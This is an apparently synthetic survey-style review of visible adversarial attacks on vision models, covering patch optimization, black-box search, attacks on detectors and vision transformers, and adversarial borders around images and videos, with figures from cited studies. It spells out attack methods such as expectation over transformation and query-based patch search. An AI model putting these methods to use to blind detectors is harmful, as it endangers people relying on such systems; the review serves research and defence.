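# Visible Adversarial Attacks: Patches, Frames, Printed Objects and 3D Segmentation

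## What visible adversarial attacks are and how they are measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The input can be a photograph, a video or a laser scan of a street. In most of the research since 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image-recognition networks, the change is small and often too faint for a person to see. In a visible attack, the change does not have to be small or faint. The attacker may cover part of a picture with a garish pattern, put a patterned border around it, add frames to a video, wear a printed shirt or place an object beside a road.

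### What the models produce

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a function that takes a colour picture, stored as three numbers between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and returns one score per class. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so it can detect two pedestrians and a bus in the same street. Semantic segmentation is finer, giving every pixel a class such as road, sky or vehicle. In 3D segmentation, the input is a point cloud, a set of 3D points that often carry colour or reflectivity, and the model gives each point a class. Many point clouds come from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

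Attacks cause different errors in different tasks. A classifier can only give the wrong label. For detectors, *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, separates attacks that hide a real object, attacks that create a false one, and attacks that change the label of a detected object. In segmentation, the damage depends on how many points the attack mislabels.

### Norms, and why a patch falls outside them

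Security work starts from a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The usual one for images is norm-bounded. The attacker receives an ordinary input $x$ with correct label $y$ and adds a change $\delta$ whose size must stay below a small limit $\varepsilon$. Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the answer gets worse:

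$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The norm boils the whole change down to one number. Three versions are in common use:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. Every pixel may change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the root.
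- L0 is a count of what changed, however much it changed. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and a pixel counts once if any of its three colour values differs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A common limit on changes to these values is an L-infinity size of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. We can compare a change of exactly that size to every value with a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in which every value changes by 0.5.

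| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 50,176 |
| 50 × 50 patch, every value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 43.3 | 2,500 |

The L2 figures are $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 8/255$ for the whole-image change and $\sqrt{7{,}500} \times 0.5$ for the patch. The patch covers only 5% of the pixels, but its L2 size is more than three times as large and its L-infinity size is sixteen times the limit. Even if the attacker faded the patch until its L2 size fell to 12.2, each change would be about 0.14, still more than four times the L-infinity limit. Measured by L0, however, the patch is the smaller change.

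A proof that no change within 8/255 can alter the label does not cover a patch that changes pixels by more than that. Likewise, a guarantee against patches does not cover faint noise over the whole image. An L0 guarantee is a partial exception because, if it allows enough changed pixels, it covers patches of any shape, and several at once, as *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out. The patches in that paper's tests covered only 24 or 25 pixels of 32-by-32 images.

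Experiments support the geometric argument. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that defences built for one type of change sometimes made models more vulnerable to another, and proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* still defends the norm-bounded threat model as useful because failing against small changes almost certainly implies failing against realistic attacks, although resisting small changes does not imply resisting realistic attacks. That inference is safest when the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker who has only a sticker cannot change every pixel slightly, so a weakness to faint noise does not by itself establish a weakness to stickers.

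### What the attacker may change instead

Visible attacks limit where the attacker can change the input instead of how large the changes can be. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adversarial patch, a region of an image or surface that the attacker may fill with any pattern. A border attack adds a frame around an image and leaves the image itself unchanged. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, had in mind someone who wants to get forbidden videos past a site's filter without spoiling them. An appended-frame attack adds frames to a video without changing the original ones. In the physical world, the attacker may control the surface of an object, such as a road sign, car or jacket, or may add whole objects to a scene.

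An $L_p$ distance is defined only between images of the same size, and some of these attacks change the size. For example, adding a border three pixels wide turns a 224 by 224 image into a 230 by 230 one.

An attack counts as visible if its rules permit noticeable changes, even if the changes it makes are hard to notice. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) appends dummy frames with a text such as "thanks for watching" and adds only faint noise to those frames. Brown and colleagues also made patches that had to stay within a small L-infinity distance of a harmless-looking design. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) separates point cloud attacks that preserve the look of the cloud from unrestricted ones. *Hide in Thicket* (2024) confines its deformations to parts of a shape where people are unlikely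 to notice them, even in a 3D-printed copy.

### Why an attacker may not need to hide

Many models run without a person checking each input, which is why Brown and colleagues thought patches were worth studying. They added that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. Fully unmanned shops are a recent example of models running without such checks, and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tests patches on the object detection these shops depend on.

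Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the fullest argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, and then ask how much freedom real attackers have. From strictest to loosest, their scale covers changes nobody could detect, changes that preserve the content, inputs that arouse no suspicion, inputs that need only carry some payload, and any input at all. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve the content, but the viewers are complicit and will tolerate odd cropping or a large background. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it anything. In 2018 they could not find a compelling case for the strictest level, where the change must be undetectable.

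Their argument also weakens the case for visible attacks, because an attacker who can do anything can use cruder methods instead of an optimized pattern. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign is easier than computing stickers for it and works every time. A study of a visible attack is therefore more informative if it includes a simple control, such as random noise or an ordinary picture of the same size.

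Researchers disagree about whether, and how well, a physical attack must be hidden. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists stealth among the things a physical attack should achieve. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) allows the pattern to be perceptible as long as it is not conspicuous. The disagreement is mostly about who is looking, since an attack needs stealth to get past a guard at a door but not an unattended camera.

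### Digital and physical attacks

Wei and colleagues draw the line at the camera. A digital attack alters pixels after the camera has captured the scene; a physical attack alters the object, or interferes with the lens, beforehand. Wang and colleagues break the physical route into two steps that a digital attack skips. The attacker first manufactures the pattern, and a sensor then samples it again under conditions $c$ that the attacker does not fully control. The model receives

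$$x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta),\, c)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for printing or building and $\mathcal{R}$ for re-sampling. Both steps lose detail. A coarse printer or dull paper degrades the pattern in $\mathcal{M}$, and distance, angle, weather and the quality of the camera degrade it in $\mathcal{R}$. This is also why faint noise travels badly into the physical world and why most physical attacks use bold, patch-like textures. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT): the attacker optimizes the pattern for its average success over random positions, sizes, angles and lighting, in the hope that the real conditions fall somewhere in that range.

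Surveys classify physical attacks in several ways. Wei and colleagues use the task under attack, the physical form (patch, light, 3D print, laser) and the attacker's access to the model. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), which covers more than 150 papers, groups attacks by task and scores them on effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, which it treats as a trilemma. A newer scheme for robots, in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), classifies each attack by where it enters the system. Under this scheme, a visual patch is an attack on perception even if it makes a robot arm move the wrong way. This distinction is useful because a wrong label and a wrong movement need separate evidence.

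### Access, goals and reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most send queries and read the answers. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) places a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box tests are less realistic but come closer to the worst case.

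A black-box attacker often relies on transfer, building the pattern on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the real target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. A universal attack uses one pattern for many inputs, so the attacker can prepare it before seeing the scene and share it with others.

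An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important test in any paper that proposes a defence, following the old security principle that a defence's method will not stay secret. They say other researchers soon showed most published defences to be faulty.

### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal. Some papers count only inputs that the model got right before the attack, while others count all inputs. The ImageNet classifier that Żołna and colleagues attacked was right on 76% of unaltered pictures, so an untargeted success rate that counted every error would be 24% even without an attack.

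Success rates also depend on how attacks are counted. *TPatch* (2024), a study of a patch that the attacker can switch on, reports that hiding attacks succeeded in 88.4% of simulated cases and reached 100% on the road. The road figure is the highest rate over any 150 consecutive video frames, so it does not mean that the patch worked better on the road. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a strict criterion, under which an attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the pedestrian even slightly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that success rates under different threat models or goals cannot be compared directly, and the same caution applies to rates counted in different ways.

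Detectors have their own measure, mean average precision (mAP). *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate it. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence required for a box to count usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes gives a curve. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. A successful attack lowers mAP, but because mAP is averaged over a whole test set, it can stay fairly high even when an attack makes the detector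 miss a pedestrian.

Segmentation uses the same ratio on pixels or points. Suppose 1,000 points belong to the road, the model labels 1,000 points as road, and 800 points are in both sets. The union is 1,200 points, so the intersection over union is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. Averaging this ratio over all classes gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

### What each kind of study can establish

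Tests on image files can cover thousands of pictures and compare each one with an identical picture without the pattern, but they don't show whether the pattern would still work once printed and photographed. Trials with printed patterns show this only for the cameras, distances and weather tested, which are usually few. They also lack exactly matched images without the pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) had to compare average confidence in frames with and without the patch, because a flight can't be repeated exactly. Tests with simulators and robots can show whether a wrong label leads to a wrong action, within the limits of the simulated world or test track. A test of a commercial product provides evidence about that version on that date, and rarely explains why it failed.

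Experiments can prove that a defence has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Certified accuracy avoids this problem, since it is the share of test inputs for which a correct answer is proved under every attack of a stated kind. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the example of 61.6% for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, which means that no attacker with such a patch can push accuracy on those test images below 61.6%, whatever the patch's pattern or position and however well the attacker knows the defence. The guarantee does not cover larger patches. On ImageNet the usual sizes are squares with sides of 23, 32 and 39 pixels, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), or about 1, 2 and 3% of the picture. The 50 by 50 patch in the example above is larger than all of them.

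## Patches tested on image files

Most experiments with adversarial patches use only image files. Researchers overwrite part of each photograph in a set with the patch and count how often the model's answer changes. Attackers who plan to print a patch usually design it on image files first.

### Optimizing a patch

The method of Brown and colleagues starts from a paste operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and writes the result over the image $x$ at location $l$. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it instead of adding to them. The attacker then picks a target class $\hat y$ and looks for the patch that maximizes

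$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomly drawn images, transformations and locations, so the best patch gives the target class the highest average log-probability. The logarithm gives extra weight to cases where the patch is still failing, because raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

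Athalye and colleagues devised EOT, the method of averaging over transformations, for solid objects such as a 3D-printed turtle. Brown and colleagues added an average over images, which pushes the optimizer towards a pattern that works on any background.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker samples from it and climbs step by step. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, use a simple form of the step. For a target class it becomes

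$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_p \log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big)$$

Suppose the target is "toaster". The program picks a random photograph, say of a dog, shrinks the current patch, turns it by ten degrees and pastes it near the left edge. The network gives "toaster" a probability of 0.02. The program then works backwards through the network and the paste operator to calculate whether raising each colour value in the patch would make "toaster" more or less likely. It moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that makes "toaster" more likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a value of 0.62 becomes 0.72 or 0.52. Raising a value of 0.95 would give 1.05, which an image file can't hold, so the program clips it to 1. The next step uses another photograph, position and angle.

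### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19, five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained one patch on all five models together, others on a single model, and others on four models to attack the fifth. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster. For every patch size, they pasted each patch and the toaster picture at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images.

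The optimized patches did far better than the toaster picture, so they don't work merely by covering part of the photograph or by showing the model a recognizable toaster. The patch tested on the held-out model also worked, but the five models include two closely related ones, VGG16 and VGG19, and holding out one of those would be a weak test.

Brown and colleagues' *Adversarial Patch* gives its success rates only as curves. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), an attacker with full access to the model needed a patch covering about 10% of the image for it to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square about 71 pixels on each side. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches shaped like a peace sign, which the optimizer kept close to a tie-dye pattern. These had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar result.

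### Smaller patches

Karmon and colleagues used a much smaller patch, 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, or about 2% of the area. They kept it in the corners so that it would rarely cover the main object. Their optimizer raised the score of the target class and lowered that of the current class at the same time.

They first made a separate patch for each picture and position, with no limit on the pixel values. These patches changed Inception v3's original label in 98% of cases. However, moving a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence, so a patch made without the averaging in Brown's objective can fail when it shifts even slightly.

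The universal version, trained on 100 images with a random image and location at each step, worked better. Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. When the patches were limited to pixel values that an image file can hold, the target class ranked first in 74.1% of cases and reached at least 90% confidence in 28.3%. Success depended heavily on the classes involved. "Baseball" was an easier target than "volcano", perhaps because a small square can show a ball's stitching but not a mountain's overall shape. Nearly every patch failed on pictures of academic gowns.

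Karmon and colleagues did not require their patches to work after rotation or rescaling, or on more than one model, so the gap between 2% and 10% doesn't mean that one group had a better algorithm.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to do little harm to a detector. A classifier outputs one label, so the patch only needs to outscore everything else in the picture. A detector labels each region separately, so the patch should only add a toaster to the list of detected objects. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) showed an example of this. Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, still recognized all the objects in a street scene that contained the toaster patch. It generates about 20,000 regions per image, far more than a patch designed for a single label can influence.

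Liu and colleagues therefore trained a patch against both the boxes and the classes that the detector outputs. They optimized the patch to minimize the detector's loss on a false label that listed the patch as the only object in the image. The default patch was 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner. On Pascal VOC 2007, a test set with 20 kinds of object, a patch aimed at a chosen class cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98%. The mAP of YOLO, a faster detector that predicts all boxes in one pass, fell from 65.7% to 1.85%. A patch trained on YOLO also reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%. For a patch without a chosen class, the paper lists YOLO's mAP as 0, but its figures for the 20 classes average 3.4%.

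Lee and Kolter found that DPatch never clips its pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, a serious flaw because nobody could save or print the resulting patches as images. They tested both methods on YOLOv3 using COCO, a larger dataset of everyday scenes. The table gives mAP in percent, with even very low-confidence detections included.

| Test | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
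| Values unrestricted, patch fixed in a corner | 55.4 | 9.2 | 0.25 |
| Values clipped, patch moved, turned and rescaled | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |

The two rows differ in more than clipping, so the flaw does not account for all of the rise from 9.2 to 39.6. The comparison within each row is fair, and DPatch performs worse in both.

Lee and Kolter argue that DPatch optimizes for the wrong goal. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and the patch sits in one cell. Once the detector finds the patch there, detecting everything else as well adds little penalty. Their own patch maximizes the loss on the true objects, so every cell containing an object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses every object.

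These patches were placed at random, so some must have covered part of an object. The clipped DPatch was only marginally more harmful than a random image, which suggests that occlusion accounts for much of its effect. Occlusion can't account for the 13.8% figure, since both patches varied over the same sizes, from 80 to 120 pixels across in a 416-pixel image. Maps of the detector's confidence also showed that most of its candidate boxes clustered at the patch. Brown and colleagues' expectation therefore holds for a patch that imitates one object, but not for patches in general. Lee and Kolter's patch, printed on ordinary paper and held in front of a webcam, stopped the detector from finding objects the patch did not touch, though it had less effect on those farther away.

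### Searching without gradients

All of these methods need gradients, so they require access to the model's internals. An attacker who can only send images and read the scores can use random search instead. The attacker changes the patch at random, keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the others, and otherwise undoes it. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) start from randomly placed coloured squares. At each query they try either a new location for the patch or a new square of colour inside it, making smaller changes as the search goes on. They tested the attack on two ImageNet classifiers, a VGG and a ResNet, using 500 images.

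| Goal | Patch (share of image) | Query limit | Success, VGG / ResNet | Success with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 20 × 20 (0.8%) | 10,000 | 87.8% / 79.5% | 98.3% / 82.2% |
| A chosen label | 40 × 40 (3.2%) | 50,000 | 72.7% / 55.6% | 99.4% / 94.8% |

When any wrong label counted as success, the search did nearly as well as the gradient attack, particularly on the ResNet, and half the images needed fewer than about 440 queries. Forcing a chosen label took many more queries, with a median of over 14,000 on the VGG and almost 35,000 on the ResNet. An operator could notice so many near-identical requests, or charge for them.

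Croce and colleagues also used the target model's scores, with 100,000 queries per patch, to search for universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels that would make the model assign a chosen label to any image. These patches succeeded in 70.8% of cases on the VGG. Patches built with full access to the ResNet, using its gradients, succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases when transferred to the VGG.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, apply this kind of search to detectors with a method called PatchBandit. It chooses where to place the patch by learning which kinds of location have worked so far. It then tries slight variations of the patch, adjusts the patch towards those that lowered the detector's confidence, and enlarges it only when progress stalls. An attack counts as a success if the confidence for the class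 that originally scored highest falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below.

| Detector | Success | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5 in one table and 49 in another, and 177 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. The smaller numbers are probably rounds, since both pairs fit 22 queries per round plus one at the start. Even 1,079 is small compared with the query budgets in Sparse-RS, although hiding one object in one image is much easier than making a universal patch.

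It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the patch merely covering part of an object. The search tends to place patches on or near objects, and the results include only optimized patches, with no random pattern of the same size for comparison. Learning where to put the patch seems to matter little, since success on YOLOv5 was 78.9% without location information, slightly higher than with it.

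### Transfer to other models

The 3.3% in Croce and colleagues' test came from patches built on a single substitute model. A patch built on several models at once should transfer better to other models, and Pintor, Angioni and colleagues tested how much better in *ImageNet-Patch* (2022). They optimized ten 50-by-50-pixel patches, each for a different target class, on three older networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 training photographs per patch. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 test images and ran 127 models on the results.

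The patches produced the target label in 26 to 61% of cases on the three models used to optimize them, but in only 2 to 11% on three ordinary models not used in the optimization. They still cut accuracy on these other models by 20 to 28 percentage points. They also often raised the target class's rank without making it the top prediction. On GoogLeNet, the target class came first in 9% of cases but was in the top five in 33%.

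Pintor and colleagues also tested three models trained to resist faint noise over the whole image. The models predicted the patch's target label in at most 0.5% of cases, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 points. The training helped somewhat against patches not designed for these models, but the results are little evidence of how the models would handle a patch optimized against them directly. Pintor and colleagues present their benchmark as a quick first check.

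In these two tests, universal patches transfer poorly when they must produce a chosen label, and better when any wrong label counts. Liu and colleagues are the exception in reporting a near-total collapse in detection accuracy when patches were transferred between detectors, and their patches had impossible pixel values.

### Vision transformers

The models discussed so far, except YOLOS, are convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbouring areas of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Every token can draw information from every other through a mechanism called attention. Several early studies suggested that this made transformers harder to attack.

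Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argued that those studies had used weak attacks. They placed a single 16 by 16 pixel patch, 0.5% of the image, exactly over the top left token and optimized it separately for each of 1,000 images. This cut the accuracy of ViT-B, a standard transformer, from 85.0% to 0.1%, and that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 80.6% to 49.0%. The paper acknowledges that the position favoured ResNet-50, since a patch in the centre could hurt a convolutional network more.

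ViT-B's apparent robustness depended on the attack. Its accuracy was 49.8% under random search and 13.5% under ordinary gradient steps. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, lowered accuracy to 3.1%, and adding a term that targets the attention mechanism lowered it to 0.1%.

Newer studies confirm that transformers are vulnerable but don't settle how they compare with convolutional networks. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four transformers they had adapted to tell people from other objects. With the patches applied, the models missed between 40% and nearly 100% of the people. But the patches covered 30 to 60% of the image, and the study didn't test random patches for comparison. They describe the result as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimized a new patch for each target, so the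 method transferred rather than the patches. Of two otherwise similar models, the one pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet missed fewer people (40% against 66%), but this is a single comparison.

PatchBandit had its lowest success rate on the transformer. Attacks also seem to transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, at least when they add faint noise to the whole image. In *NAT* (2025), noise built on a convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 84% of the time and transformers 25% of the time. It is an open question whether patches show the same gap.

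### Explanations of why patches work

Brown and colleagues thought that patches exploit the way classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to find the most salient one. In their view, a patch works because it is more salient than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch is the most salient part of the image to the network. They took 2,800 patched images and changed pixels across the whole image, step by step, until the original label returned or the target label disappeared. If the patch were the most salient part, most of the change should have fallen on it. But the most heavily changed 42 by 42 pixel window overlapped the patch in only 0.1 to 5.4% of cases, depending on the measure and the kind of patch. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time,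 so most of these results are below chance. They concluded that the patch is not particularly salient to the network.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. A patch that already produces an overwhelming score may determine the answer and still have small gradients, because slight changes to its pixels leave the score overwhelming.

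Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, examined the local scores behind a network's answer. A network such as ResNet-50 computes features at a grid of positions and averages them. The features at each position amount to a local vote on the label. Each vote can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so even a small patch can affect most of the votes. With a patch on 3% of the pixels, the share of wrong local votes on ImageNet rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong in 99.9% of cases.

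But 59.9% of the votes were wrong without any patch, so the patch's effect must also depend on the size of the wrong votes, not just their number. Xiang and colleagues found that patches create extremely large scores for the wrong class at some positions, and a few extreme values can dominate an average. Suppose 44 of 49 positions favour the right class by 5 points each and the other five favour the wrong class by 60 each. The totals are 220 and 300, so the wrong class wins. In this sense Brown and colleagues were right about salience, since the patch can supply most of the evidence even where the gradients barely reflect it.

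Transformers instead combine information through attention. The model compares each token's query with every token's key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. If all their scores are equal, each gets about 0.5% of the attention, but if one key scores 10 points more than the rest, its token gets 99%. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained transformers the queries tend to lie close together, so moving a patch's key towards them can draw the attention of nearly all tokens to the patch at once.

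Their best evidence comes from DETR, a transformer-based detector. They optimized a patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, ignoring the detector's output. In one version of DETR, this patch lowered mAP from 54.4% to 2.1%, while a patch trained on the output in the usual way lowered it to 31.8%. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, and the mAP calculation excluded boxes that lay mostly under it. In another version, the attention patch was only slightly more effective, lowering mAP to 29.5% compared with 34.9%, and smaller patches showed no advantage. On ViT-B, ordinary optimization steps with momentum had produced nearly the full effect without any attention term. Capturing attention is evidently sufficient in some models, but these results don't show that every successful patch on a transformer works that way.

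Two later findings further limit the attention explanation. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), vision transformers concentrate attention on uninformative background tokens even in ordinary pictures, so drawing strong attention is not harmful in itself. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that attacks of this type do not transfer to newer detectors with deformable attention, where each token attends to only a few chosen points. Attackers have targeted those detectors with one patch that redirects the chosen points and a second that carries the harmful pattern.

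### What image files leave out

In all the file tests above, the pattern is not degraded by printing and photographing, as a physical patch is, and it never bends with a surface or catches glare. A good average under EOT can also hide failures on the unaltered camera image, so MohajerAnsari and colleagues judge success on that image and record the average separately.

Small trials in these papers suggest that the losses can be large. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a commercial recognition app, and it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had changed both the model and the medium, so the cause could be poor transfer, poor printing or both. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch made for a bottle and reported four photographs of it. In two, YOLOv5 took the bottle for a chair or a television. The other two showed bottles that the patch was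 not made for. YOLOv5 still detected a bottle in each, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but placed the box badly. Neither of these last two results would have counted as a success under the paper's test for image files.

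## Borders around pictures and extra frames in videos

A patch hides the part of the image it covers, which is a problem for an attacker who wants people to see the whole picture. Border attacks and appended-frame attacks leave the original content unchanged. The papers use "frame" to mean either a border around a picture or a single still image in a video.

Żołna and colleagues consider an uploader who wants to get a forbidden video past a site's filter, and an attack that leaves the content alone suits that aim. Chen and colleagues add that putting the pattern at the end is practical, because some videos may be added to but not edited, and viewers expect a closing card anyway.

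### Training a border

A border $W$ pixels wide around a picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $2W(h+w+2W)$ pixels. Around a 224 by 224 picture, a border 1 pixel wide has 900 pixels, or 1.8% of the enlarged picture, and a border 4 pixels wide has 3,648, or 6.8%.

Żołna and colleagues start by filling the border with random numbers. A sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, so every value is a legal colour and the method needs no clipping. The program then puts the same border around a batch of 32 training pictures, reads the probability $f_{y_i}(\hat x_i)$ that the classifier gives to the right label $y_i$ of each framed picture $\hat x_i$, and changes the border to lower

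$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_{y_i}(\hat x_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures. After five passes through the ImageNet training set the border is finished, and the attacker can put it around any new picture without further computation. For a video, the same border goes around every frame, so it doesn't flicker.

The tests used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a video network on UCF101, a set of clips that each show people performing one of 101 actions. The video network reads 16 consecutive frames at a time. Żołna and colleagues also tried a black border and a border of random noise as controls. The table gives accuracy in percent on pictures and videos not used in training.

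| Test | Border | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (76.13 without a border) | Black | 72.99 | 72.9 | 72.39 | 72.34 |
| | Random | 70.13 | 67.63 | 68.36 | 67.25 |
| | Trained | 10.53 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| UCF101 (85.95 without a border) | Black | 84.94 | 84.73 | 84.75 | 84.59 |
| | Random | 82.57 | 80.53 | 81.11 | 79.74 |
| | Trained | 65.77 | 22.12 | 9.45 | 2.05 |

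Random noise around the edge of a picture lowers the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The rest of the damage from an adversarial border comes from its training. Videos look more resistant to borders of the same width, and the difference is larger than it appears in the table because the video frames measure only 112 by 112 pixels. A border 4 pixels wide makes up about 13% of the enlarged video frame, nearly twice its share of an ImageNet picture.

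ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would be right about 0.1% of the time. The attacked network came close to doing this, labelling most pictures as a maypole even when Żołna and colleagues trained the border again. They suspect that the colours of a maypole are easy to imitate in a thin strip. The attack also works with other target classes. With eight chosen at random and a width of 4, the network gave the target label to between 99.15% and 99.98% of pictures.

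Heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the label are strongest at the edges of framed pictures, although the paper has only a few examples. Such a thin border can affect the label because all four of its sides can influence every position in ResNet-50's final grid, as the *PatchGuard* measurements imply.

For the same number of pixels, the border seems to do more harm than the patches of Karmon et al. and Brown et al. But the border always sits in the same place, while their patches had to be optimized for changing positions, and Żołna et al. concede that the comparison is awkward.

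### Resizing and cropping

Many systems resize their inputs. Żołna and colleagues tested three ways of keeping the ImageNet input at 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Order of steps | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the border and let the picture grow | 10.53 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Add the border, then shrink everything | 56.12 | 20 | 5.32 | 1.19 |
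| Shrink the picture, then add the border | 33.87 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Paint the border over the picture's edge | 43.78 | 3.2 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Of these, shrinking everything is the only step a website could take after the upload. It blends the border with the neighbouring pixels, which defeats the attack on many pictures at a width of 1 but on very few at a width of 4. Even that result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the border was trained without any shrinking. An attacker who knew the site's input size could include the shrinking in the training loop, much as EOT includes rotation.

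The gap between 10.53% and 33.87% at a width of 1 is odd, since both borders were trained for their own setting and have almost the same number of pixels. One possible reason is that the enlarged picture gives the network an extra row and column of positions at the edge. ResNet-50 halves each side of the picture five times, rounding up, so 224 pixels become 7 positions and 226 pixels become 8.

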